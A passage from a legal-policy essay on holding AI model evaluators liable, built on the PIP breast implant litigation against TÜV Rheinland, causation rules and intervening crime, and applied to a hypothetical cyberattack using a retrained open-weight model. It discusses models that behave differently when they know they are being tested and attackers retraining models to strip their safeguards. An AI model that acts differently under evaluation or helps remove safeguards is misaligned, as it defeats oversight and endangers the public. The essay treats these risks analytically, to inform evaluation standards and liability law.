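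An indemnity is the developer's promise to reimburse the evaluator for claims brought by others. It changes who finally pays but leaves the patients' rights untouched. It protects the evaluator only as far as the developer can pay. In the large version of the hospital case, the developer might go bankrupt just when the evaluator needed the money, leaving the evaluator as the last solvent defendant, as Lucas described. Courts also often refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing.

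Even when the developer can pay, a full indemnity removes much of the evaluator's financial reason to be careful. It also gives the evaluator a stake in the survival of the company it is supposed to judge. A law that relies on liability to keep evaluators honest should therefore require them to disclose any indemnity and to bear part of each loss themselves.

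## Deciding how hard the evaluator must look: the PIP breast implant cases

A patient with the right to sue must still show that the evaluator was careless, so a liability rule must specify how hard the evaluator should have looked. Courts have debated this at length in litigation over breast implants. From late 2002, a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled implants with an unapproved silicone gel while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, kept approving its quality system. PIP collapsed in 2010, and thousands of women sued TÜV. Germany's courts concluded that TÜV had done its job, but France's highest civil court, applying the same European legislation, concluded that it had not.

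### How PIP hid the gel

TÜV was PIP's notified body, meaning a private firm that an EU member state designates to check products or manufacturers before sale. It first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, so in March 2004 TÜV also certified the implant's design. Auditors from TÜV and a French sister company inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

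The approved design called for a medical gel made by the American company NuSil. A criminal investigation, summarized in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), established that PIP had used a different, cheaper gel since October 2002. Before each announced inspection, PIP's staff switched production back to the approved method, hid every trace of the other gel, and deleted their purchases of it from the company's computer records.

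But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. An auditor who compared purchases with production would have had to ask what was inside the implants.

French health inspectors uncovered the fraud on March 16 and 17, 2010, after the implants had ruptured at an abnormal rate. PIP was in liquidation two weeks later, having sold nearly a million defective implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports an estimate of 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America. About 30,000 were women in France, where more than half had their implants removed. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for crimes that included defrauding the certifier, TÜV. TÜV has relied on that conviction ever since. TÜV Rheinland's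 *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company as one of those PIP deceived.

### What EU law asked of a notified body

The EU's 1993 medical devices directive made the manufacturer responsible for making a safe product and for running a quality system, the procedures meant to keep production consistent. The notified body audited that system and examined the design file. After approval, it had to inspect the manufacturer periodically to check that staff were following the procedures. It could also visit unannounced and run tests, but the directive did not require this.

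TÜV never tested PIP's implants. TÜV Rheinland explains in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that its task was to certify PIP's quality management system, as EU law required for this type of device. A woman who knew that her implant carried the European CE mark could easily have assumed that someone independent had tested the product. An AI auditor who reviews a developer's safety procedures without running the model does similar work, and the public may likewise assume that the auditor tested the model.

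### Schmitt and the German rulings

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. She lost twice. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, then asked the EU's top court what the directive required.

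In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply with the directive, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect the people who receive the devices, but it left it to national law whether those people could claim compensation.

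*Defective medical devices*, by the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017), calls this somewhat circular because the notified body still has discretion to decide which steps are necessary. It also lists questions the ruling left open, including what counts as evidence of a problem and when a notified body ought to have become aware of it. The later cases depended largely on those two questions.

Schmitt's own claim failed in June 2017. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof noted that TÜV had made eight announced visits before her operation, and accepted the lower court's finding that nothing had given TÜV cause for suspicion. Of the alleged warnings, one issued by an American regulator in 2001 concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV had not heard of it until 2011. Another, a British report from December 2000, concerned soya oil fillings. Schmitt's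 lawyers also argued that silicone implants were so dangerous, and the silicone so easy to swap, that the product itself was a reason for closer checks. The court replied that this was only an abstract danger, which was not enough even for the highest risk class.

Her lawyers had filed a French regulator's report with the lower court without explaining what it showed. When they later relied on its account of extra monitoring from 2002, the judges refused to consider it because it was too late.

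The same court ruled more favourably for patients in February 2020. A health insurer wanted TÜV to reimburse €50,287.15 for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) rejected the insurer's argument that the women could rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV, but held that patients could sue a notified body for breaking the certification rules because those rules exist to protect patients' health.

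The court reasoned in part that a certifier answerable only to the manufacturer risks a lawsuit for being too strict but nothing for being too lax, so patients need their own claim to balance this. It also noted that the EU uses notified bodies instead of approval by a public authority, and that a German authority could have to pay damages for carelessly approving a dangerous medicine. Both arguments apply to an accredited AI evaluator, at least where the law requires its clearance before a model is released.

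The court sent the insurer's claim back to Nuremberg to establish whether TÜV had broken any rule. Patients in Germany do not seem to have gained anything in the end. In November 2023 TÜV Rheinland announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions in its favor, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also dismissed claims. This account comes from the company and leaves out the 2020 ruling, but it suggests that the women had a right to sue and lost on the standard of care.

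### The French rulings

French courts reversed one another for a decade. About 1,600 women and half a dozen distributors sued TÜV for more than €50 million in total, and the commercial court in Toulon ruled against TÜV on November 14, 2013, as reported in DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). The court held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. TÜV had to pay €5.8 million provisionally.

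A Paris civil court took the opposite view in September 2014. It found no proof that TÜV was at fault, although it ordered PIP's insurer, Allianz, to pay the claimant a provisional €12,000, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. On July 2, 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon judgment, finding that TÜV had met its obligations. It rejected the distributors' €28 million claim, and the women had to repay what they had received, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

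The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed that decision on October 10, 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court. In a much larger case, involving about 20,000 women in 14 countries, a Toulon court ordered TÜV in January 2017 to pay each claimant €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.

The appeal over those payments went to Aix-en-Provence, where the court reached the opposite result from 2015. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021) records that on February 11, 2021, the judges accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV certified. The €3,000 payments were an advance for anxiety, pending a medical assessment of each woman, and totaled about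 €40 million for the successful claimants.

Two other appeal courts ruled that year. The Versailles court rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found TÜV at fault in its supervision of PIP, but only from September 1, 2006 to April 6, 2010, which left several hundred women with nothing. It set the advance for the others at €3,000 or €6,000, depending on what each woman had asked for.

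On May 25, 2023, the Cour de cassation made the finding of carelessness final against both TÜV and the French sister company that had supplied auditors. It also quashed the Versailles decision and the Paris court's time limit, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for too long a period, starting with implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, by their own account, TÜV's auditors should have caught it during a visit on November 24 to 26, 2004. The Cour de cassation called this a contradiction and sent the remaining issues to the appeal court in Lyon.

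Full compensation costs far more than the advances. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women received that average, TÜV would owe about €223 million, but 13 cases are too few for a reliable forecast.

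Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two later rulings by the Cour de cassation, from January 31 and June 5, 2024. They take the PIP cases to mean that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections, whether unannounced or called for by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. A drafter relying on the French position should check what the Lyon court has decided since, because its judgments can be appealed to the Cour de cassation again.

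### Why the courts disagreed

The German and French courts had different evidence. In Schmitt's case, both sides accepted that TÜV did not regularly look at PIP's business records. She argued that it should have, but the Luxembourg ruling defeated that argument. The French judges had the file from the criminal investigation, in which TÜV's auditors had said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during visits between November 2004 and February 2009. The French courts therefore asked what a careful auditor would have noticed in records that TÜV's auditors had already opened.

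The German court listed the November 2004 visit among the inspections that showed TÜV doing its job, while French judges found that TÜV should have caught PIP on that visit. Schmitt had her operation four years later, so the French findings would have given her a strong case on fault.

TÜV answered before the Cour de cassation that an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of raw materials, work out how many implants had used it, and then allow for old stock and canceled orders. It argued that nobody would do this without already being suspicious, and that the professional standards for such audits called only for periodic visits and sampling. This would be a good argument if purchases had fallen by a fifth, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel and made three years' worth of implants.

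The courts also disagreed about whether an auditor must be more suspicious when a product is dangerous. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held that the duty of vigilance was stronger for products already suspected of harming patients, and that TÜV therefore had to use PIP's accounts to trace its raw materials. The German judges had rejected almost the same reasoning because it relied on an abstract danger. The Cour de cassation did not need to choose between these views, because the missing purchases were enough by themselves. Read narrowly, its ruling is consistent with Schmitt, because an auditor can have no duty to search the accounts and still have to react to an obvious anomaly in those it does examine.

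Unfortunately, under this narrow reading, TÜV's auditors would have had a better defense if they had never opened the purchasing records. An AI evaluator's lawyer could for the same reason advise the client to ask the developer for fewer documents.

### What the EU changed, and what it repeated in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) urged notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least every third year. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, then made unannounced visits a legal duty and required notified bodies to check samples of devices against the technical file. For higher-risk devices, the minimum is one such visit every five years, on top of ordinary audits at least once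 a year. PIP's fraud lasted about seven and a half years, so this minimum would have guaranteed only one surprise visit. That visit might well have exposed the fraud, since PIP hid the gel only when it knew inspectors were coming.

The 1993 directive also required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and the Regulation adds that the cover must match the risk of the devices they certify. Article 31 of the EU AI Act repeats the basic duty for notified bodies that assess AI systems. They need "appropriate" insurance unless their member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum amount of cover.

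Compulsory insurance can fund claims, but it does not create a right to claim. The EU's Court of Justice held this in Schmitt about the old directive, as Palmer and Campbell explain, and would probably hold the same about Article 31. Someone injured after a careless AI assessment in Europe would still depend on national tort law, which can matter a great deal, as it did for the women with PIP implants.

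Article 31 also covers fewer evaluators than one might expect. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act sends two main groups of systems to notified bodies:

- AI that is part of a product, or is itself a product, for which other EU law already requires a notified body, such as many medical devices and lifts.
- Certain biometric systems, including those that identify people remotely or infer their emotions, unless the developer has fully applied the official European technical standards and chooses to assess itself.

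Developers of most other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, assess the systems themselves. General-purpose models do not go to notified bodies. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers, who have separate duties. For the most powerful models, these duties include testing the model and reducing serious risks. The open-weight model in the hospital case would therefore have needed no notified body's approval in Europe, and an outside evaluator that cleared it would have had no duty under Article 31 to take out liability insurance.

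The Act reproduces some of the old weakness for the biometric systems that do go to notified bodies. The notified body must periodically audit the developer's quality system and may run additional tests during those audits, but the Act does not require it to arrive unannounced. Legislators, writing after the PIP affair, could have copied that requirement from the Medical Device Regulation.

### Three ways to write the duty

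A drafter can require evaluators to run a fixed list of tests, to follow up warning signs, or, more generally, to take the care of a competent professional. The PIP litigation helps compare these standards because TÜV's conduct looks different under each.

A fixed list of checks is the easiest rule to follow and to insure against breaching, and a court can apply it with little expert evidence. But TÜV more or less completed the checks on its list without discovering the fraud. PIP knew what the auditors would inspect and when they would come, and it prepared the factory accordingly. An AI developer could similarly train a model until it passes the prescribed tests, perhaps without any dishonest intent. A list in a statute also goes out of date before the legislature gets around to amending it, so the statute should let a regulator revise it.

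A duty to follow up warning signs requires little work while nothing looks wrong, and it directs effort to the suspicious cases. The French rulings exposed its weakness, which is that an evaluator who sees little may find no signs to follow up. The drafter can address this by specifying the records an evaluator must obtain, and by covering any signs in them that the evaluator noticed or that a competent evaluator would have noticed. Stating whether a general danger counts as a warning sign would also help. The German judges required something specific to the manufacturer or the device, so a legislature that wants evaluators to be more suspicious of high-risk models will have to say so in the statute.

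A general duty of care is the most flexible option, and it would probably have made TÜV liable without any argument about what counted as a warning sign. It is also the least predictable for evaluators, who have no settled professional standard to follow and may learn only at trial what they should have done.

These rules would lead to different results in the invented hospital attack. Suppose the evaluator never tried retraining the open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Under a fixed list that omitted retraining, the evaluator did nothing wrong. Under a duty limited to warning signs, its lawyer would argue that retraining is a well-known but abstract danger, like the risk of someone swapping the silicone. The patients would need something more specific, such as a published demonstration that the developer's previous model had lost its safeguards after an afternoon's training. Under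 a general duty of care, they would probably persuade a court that the omission was careless.

The best rule for AI probably combines three requirements. The regulator would prescribe a short list of minimum tests, which should include retraining for every open-weight model. The statute would add a duty to investigate anything in the required records or test results that would make a competent evaluator suspicious. A general duty of professional care would cover the rest. Whether completing the list should be a complete defense is a separate choice, but if it were, evaluators would have little reason to look at anything else.

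The evaluator also needs the power to do what the law expects of it. Notified bodies could visit PIP without warning because the directive gave them that right. If an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission for each document and each test, courts cannot fairly hold it liable for failing to investigate what the developer refused to allow, but they can hold it liable for clearing the model without mentioning the refusal.

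### What would count as a warning sign

The most worrying sign in an AI evaluation is evidence that the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 dangerous requests in an obvious test format, and it refuses them all. The evaluator then disguises 200 similar requests as ordinary customer traffic, and the model complies with six. If the format made no difference, the chance of all six failures being in the disguised group would be about 1 in 2,000. The first 500 refusals are therefore very little evidence of how the model will behave in public. An evaluator that reported them without the six failures would be in a worse position than TÜV was.

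A competent evaluator would follow this up by running more disguised tests and asking the developer for records of how the model behaves with real users. If it still could not settle the matter, it would have to qualify or refuse the clearance. METR at least recorded the problem in its March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 review.

If most advanced models show some awareness of being tested, signs of it won't help an evaluator decide which model deserves extra attention, and a court might dismiss them as another abstract danger. That is a good reason to put disguised testing on the minimum list and to reserve the follow-up duty for unusually large differences.

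A closer parallel to the missing gel would be a sign that the developer had given the evaluator one version of a model and released another, whether through fraud or because an engineer made a late change. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can easily check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file it tested with that of the published file. With a model that stays on the developer's servers, the evaluator could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of its tests without telling anyone. This is the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit, and it costs much less than sending auditors to a factory.

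Records can also conflict. If a developer says it stopped training a model in June, but its computing logs show a large training run on the same model in July, the evaluator should ask what the run was for. There may be an innocent explanation, but an evaluator that had both records and never asked would have trouble distinguishing its conduct from that of TÜV's auditors.

### Judging care while the methods are changing

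Courts have dealt with changing professional knowledge before, mostly in medicine. In the English case Roe v Minister of Health (1954), two men were paralyzed after spinal injections in 1947. The court found that disinfectant had seeped into the anesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Doctors knew about this danger by the time of the trial but not in 1947, so the hospital was not negligent. Courts should likewise not hold an AI evaluator negligent for missing an attack that nobody had described when it issued its clearance. If the evaluator later confirms that the clearance still holds, courts should judge that confirmation by what was known when it was made.

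An evaluator should not be excused merely because its competitors were equally lax. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeal court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and radios were cheap. Retraining tests for open-weight models seem similar, since the method is public and costs little compared with the harm it could reveal.

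English courts are more deferential to professional opinion. Under Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not negligent, even if others would have acted differently. Since Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), a judge can reject that body's view if it does not withstand logical analysis. This approach would suit AI evaluation fairly well while experts disagree in good faith about methods. But the field has so few evaluators that a "responsible body" of opinion might consist of the defendant and a few close colleagues, so the judge would have to examine their reasons closely.

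The fairest evidence would often be the evaluator's own file. A court could ask what the evaluator knew about the model, which tests it considered, and why it left some out. It could compare the work with the evaluator's published methods and with what it had done for other clients at about the same time. A clearance that stated its level on Brundage and colleagues' assurance scale would also help. A statute could require evaluators to record their testing decisions before issuing a clearance and to keep the records for, say, ten years. That would protect a careful evaluator against hindsight and give an injured patient better evidence than a redacted summary.

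## Connecting the evaluator's mistake to harm done by someone else

Patients who have the right to sue and can prove that the evaluator was careless must also prove factual causation, meaning that a competent evaluation would have prevented the attack on the hospitals. They must then persuade the court that the evaluator should be liable for harm from a crime that a stranger chose to commit.

### Would a careful evaluation have prevented the attack?

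Courts usually apply the "but-for" test, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. The plaintiff must show that it more likely than not would not have, which courts often express as a probability above 50 percent (Robertson 2009). In a railway case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Cause-in-Fact*, a speeding train hit a car at a crossing and killed a passenger. The passenger's widow lost her claim because she could not show that a train keeping to the speed limit would have missed the car.

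A defendant can win on causation alone. When 7 World Trade Center collapsed on September 11, 2001, it destroyed the electricity substation underneath, and the building's developer was among those sued. In *Aegis Ins. Servs., Inc. v. 7 World Trade Co* (2013), a federal appeals court assumed that the developer had been negligent and still ruled in its favor, because any such negligence had not caused the collapse.

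In the hospital case, the patients have to prove a chain of three steps. The probabilities here are invented, and each assumes that the steps before it happened:

1. A competent test would have found that retraining removes the model's safeguards (60 percent).
2. The developer would then have kept the model private, or changed it enough to prevent the attack (50 percent).
3. The attacker would not have managed with another model or with public information (70 percent).

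The chance that careful work would have prevented the attack is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 percent. The patients would much more likely have been hurt anyway, so their claim fails. A claim that depends on several steps is hard to prove even when each step is likely, since three steps that are each 80 percent likely have a combined probability of only 51 percent.

Jurors rarely multiply probabilities, and the patients' lawyer would prefer that they consider each step separately. If each step were 60 percent likely, jurors could accept all three and find for the patients, even though the whole chain would be only about 22 percent likely. The but-for test concerns the injury itself, so the judge should tell jurors to consider the chain as a whole.

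The patients have an unusual advantage in proving the first step, because anyone can still download an open-weight model years later, so an expert witness can run the omitted test on the same file. The expert would have to use only methods that a competent evaluator knew about at the time of the evaluation.

### What the developer would have done with a bad result

The second step depends heavily on whether an adverse finding binds the developer. The table shows how much this matters under different invented probabilities.

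| Circumstances | Test finds the danger | Release stops or changes | Attacker has no substitute | Attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Law forbids release without clearance | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Clearance required, and the evaluator skipped an obvious test | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Clearance required, obvious test skipped, but similar models are freely available | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

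Only the patients in the third row would win. A legislature that makes clearances compulsory therefore exposes evaluators to more liability, even if the statute never mentions liability. An evaluator whose advice developers routinely ignore has a strong defense, though being ignored is a poor reason to excuse it from liability.

Where evaluation is voluntary, the patients would need evidence of how the developer would have reacted. They could look for it in the developer's published safety framework, its internal messages and its response to earlier warnings. Much of this evidence is in the developer's files, and the developer may be bankrupt or uncooperative by the trial.

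A legislature could help by requiring courts to presume that the developer would have acted on an adverse finding, unless the evaluator proves otherwise. Many American courts already make a similar presumption in lawsuits over missing product warnings. Without such a rule, the burden of proof stays with the patients. A comment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* keeps that burden on the claimant even in toxic exposure cases, where causation is often especially hard to prove.

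### Whether the attacker would have managed anyway

*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) cites a 1988 California case in which the claimant sued someone who had given a car to an unfit driver. The claim failed because there was no evidence that the driver would have been unable to get a car elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would have a complete defense if the hacker could have downloaded a similar model in ten minutes.

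Victims of a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, had more success. Devin Kelley, a former airman, killed 26 people at a church there in 2017. The Air Force had not reported his domestic violence conviction, which barred him from buying guns (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting*, 2022). Judge Xavier Rodriguez found it more likely than not that proper reporting would have deterred Kelley from the shooting, according to Legal Newsline. In 2022 he ordered the government to pay more than $230 million, according to *Air Force Fought Families of Texas Church Shooting Victims 'Tooth and Nail'* (2022). The government settled for $144.5 million the next year, before an appeals court had ruled on the judge's reasoning.

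The Air Force was at fault for failing to pass on information that would have stopped a sale, not for selling or firing the rifle. This makes the case more like a bad evaluation than most product cases are. The second step was easy to prove because ASIS International's *U.S. Air Force Held Partly Liable for 2017 Texas Mass Shooting* reports the judge's finding that Kelley would have failed the background check. Refusing to clear an AI model would have the same effect only if the law made the refusal binding.

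Some evaluators already collect evidence about substitutes for the model. In an "uplift" trial, one group of people attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another uses only the internet. A large difference between the groups would support the patients' case, while a small one would support the evaluator's and could also suggest that clearing the model was not careless. If police recover the attacker's computer, its contents might settle the question, for example by showing weeks of failed attempts with other models.

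### Compensation for a lost chance

Some courts avoid an all-or-nothing result by treating the lost chance itself as an injury. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 percent to 25 percent. He would probably have died within five years even with a timely diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court let his estate's claim proceed. In Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), Massachusetts's highest court endorsed proportional damages, under which the defendant pays in proportion to the chance its carelessness destroyed.

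With the original figures, a patient with $1 million in losses would recover $210,000 from the evaluator instead of nothing. If the rule also covered property, the evaluator would owe $252 million of the $1.2 billion in property losses in the large version of the case.

This would be a big extension of existing law. The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, where doctors can draw on survival statistics from many patients. Nobody has comparable data on how developers respond to bad evaluations. A patient also goes to a doctor to protect a chance of recovery, while the hospital patients had no dealings with the evaluator. And a careless evaluator would owe some damages after almost every attack, including the many that careful work would not have stopped.

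English courts are more restrictive about physical injury. In Gregg v Scott (2005), the House of Lords rejected a cancer patient's claim for a reduced chance of recovery. But for financial loss, Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons (1995) allows a claimant to recover for a substantial chance that a third party would have acted differently. A software company suing over a careless clearance might use that rule if it is unclear how the developer would have reacted had the evaluator not cleared the model, but the injured patients probably couldn't.

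A legislature that wants to allow lost-chance claims could limit them to evaluators that skipped a prescribed test. It should also make damages proportional in strong cases. If a claimant who lost a 60 percent chance of avoiding the harm recovers everything, and one who lost a 21 percent chance recovers 21 percent, evaluators will pay for more harm than they cause.

### When a stranger's crime ends the evaluator's responsibility

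A crime does not automatically excuse someone else's earlier carelessness. In the English case Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took her jewelry. The decorator was liable because theft was the risk he should have guarded against.

Two sections of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts take a similar approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. Section 34 then limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. An evaluator that never tried retraining the model was careless because someone might retrain it and use it to hurt people, which is what happened in the cyberattack on the hospital. If the evaluator's only mistake had been to miss the model's bad advice about drug doses, it would not be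 liable for the cyberattack under section 34.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that these sections, read together with a third on duty, do not describe what American courts do. States that bar claims against drivers who leave their keys in a car that is then stolen outnumber states that allow them by about two to one. The highest courts of New York and Illinois rejected claims by shooting victims against gun manufacturers. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies whose fertilizer, it alleged, the bombers had used. In 1999, the appeals court in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* held that the companies owed no duty and had not proximately caused the bombing, and it would not let a jury consider either point.

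These decisions help an evaluator less than they seem to. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that a person who takes on a genuine duty to protect a victim from someone else's wrong can be liable for that wrong, and they note that a gun manufacturer has not undertaken to protect anyone. An evaluator that agrees to test for misuse has arguably undertaken to protect people from it. If a court found such an undertaking under section 324A, it would have little reason to treat the misuse itself as an excuse for the evaluator.

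Their discussion of doctors suggests a better defense. In some states, a doctor who fails to warn that a drug causes drowsiness can be liable to people whom the patient injures while driving, because the patient relied on the doctor's expertise. Courts often reject the claim if the danger came from a condition the patient already knew about, such as epilepsy. An evaluator could likewise argue that the developer already knew that retraining removes safeguards and needed no warning. This argument would be persuasive if the developer had decided to publish the model regardless, but much less so if it hired the evaluator to find out whether the safeguards would survive retraining.

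A drafter can avoid most of this argument by providing that deliberate misuse does not relieve an evaluator of liability if the evaluation was meant to cover that kind of misuse.

### Knowingly helping someone else's wrong

The patients might also claim that the evaluator aided and abetted a wrong. This claim requires much more than carelessness, and it may be unavailable under a statute that does not expressly provide for it. In Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver (1994), a bank serving as trustee for bondholders had reason to doubt the appraisal of the land securing the bonds, but agreed to postpone an independent review until after a new bond issue. The issuer defaulted before the review was complete. The Supreme Court held that investors could not sue the bank for aiding securities fraud, because the text of the main antifraud provision did not include aiding.

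Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) arose under a federal terrorism statute that does allow such claims. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services they offered everyone else and had not knowingly given substantial help with the attack.

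The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these ideas to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and she sued the app's maker and Google. The court said that an aider must actually know of the wrong, so negligence or even recklessness in not knowing is not enough. It let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's internal research had revealed the dangers of the underlying model, and that Google had then supplied computing services tailored to the app's maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no trial tested those allegations.

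An evaluator that missed the retraining problem did not know about it, so it could not be an aider under this rule. One that saw the safeguards fail and cleared the model anyway would be at serious risk of liability, because an evaluation is tailored to a single client. Since this evaluator knew nothing about the attacker, the patients would have to argue that it helped the developer release a dangerous model. Whether someone can aid another party's negligence is unsettled, and the American Law Institute included a section on the question in a 2024 draft.

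### What open weights change

Recent lawsuits against AI developers mostly concern chatbots that the developers run on their own servers. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured 27. OpenAI had removed one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025, but a second remained active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

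These cases have resolved few questions about causation so far. The December 2026 order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation concerned disclosure of the shooter's conversations. In April, a federal judge let a case over a murder-suicide continue because a parallel state case might not resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

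The Garcia court did find that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A developer that releases a model's weights loses that control, since it cannot close users' accounts, read their conversations or withdraw the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should answer for misuse by others, as nuclear operators do when their security is inadequate. But a nuclear operator still has the plant and can post more guards. After an open-weight release, neither the developer nor the evaluator can do much, so a court has to judge them almost entirely on what they did beforehand. That is a reason to expect more care before release, but it does not help prove what that care would have achieved.

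The patients may not even be able to prove which model the attacker used. A hosted service keeps logs, while a downloaded model can run on a private computer and leave no trace outside it. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug according to their market shares, because she could not identify whose pills her mother had taken. That solution suited manufacturers of an essentially identical drug, but it would be unfair to evaluators who had examined different models with different degrees of care.

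Claims may also arrive years after the clearance. A limitation period usually starts when the victim is injured or discovers the injury, so it gives the evaluator no fixed end date. A "statute of repose" would set one, because it runs from the defendant's act. Late claims should still often fail on causation, because an attacker who had no substitute for the model on the day of release may have a dozen within four years. This is why the last row of the table falls to 17 percent. An evaluator is therefore most exposed to liability when it clears the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability.

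### Whether the altered model is still the one the evaluator cleared

The evaluator's lawyer will say that the evaluator cleared a model with safeguards, and that the attacker used a different one. Henderson writes in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a developer could similarly argue that a terrorist group broke the causal link by retraining the model to get past its safeguards.

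Product law offers some support. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory owner had cut a hole in a molding machine's safety gate, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial alteration that made a safe machine dangerous, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. But in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), where someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using the machine without its guard.

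An evaluator is closer to the party that should have given a warning, because it supplies only information. Whether the safeguards survive retraining is also one of the main things a misuse evaluation of an open-weight model should establish. If removing the safeguards excused the evaluator, its clearance would cover only attackers who left them in place. The patients therefore have the better argument when the attacker did little more than stop the model refusing requests.

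The evaluator's argument becomes stronger as the alteration grows. Suppose the attacker had trained the model on a large private collection of hacking tools, giving it abilities it had lacked. The danger would come mainly from the added material, and no reasonable evaluation could have covered everything strangers might add. A court could ask whether the dangerous ability was already present in the published parameters. A statute could go further and make the evaluator responsible only for alterations that use less than a set amount of computing power, say 1 percent of what was used to train the original model. Regulators would have to revise that figure as retraining became cheaper.

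The wording of the clearance also matters. An evaluator hired to assess only the developer's hosted version has not cleared a later release of the model's parameters. But if the evaluator knew that an open release was planned and wrote only that "the model" met the standard, it would struggle to argue later that its clearance covered just the hosted version.

### How far the older cases fit

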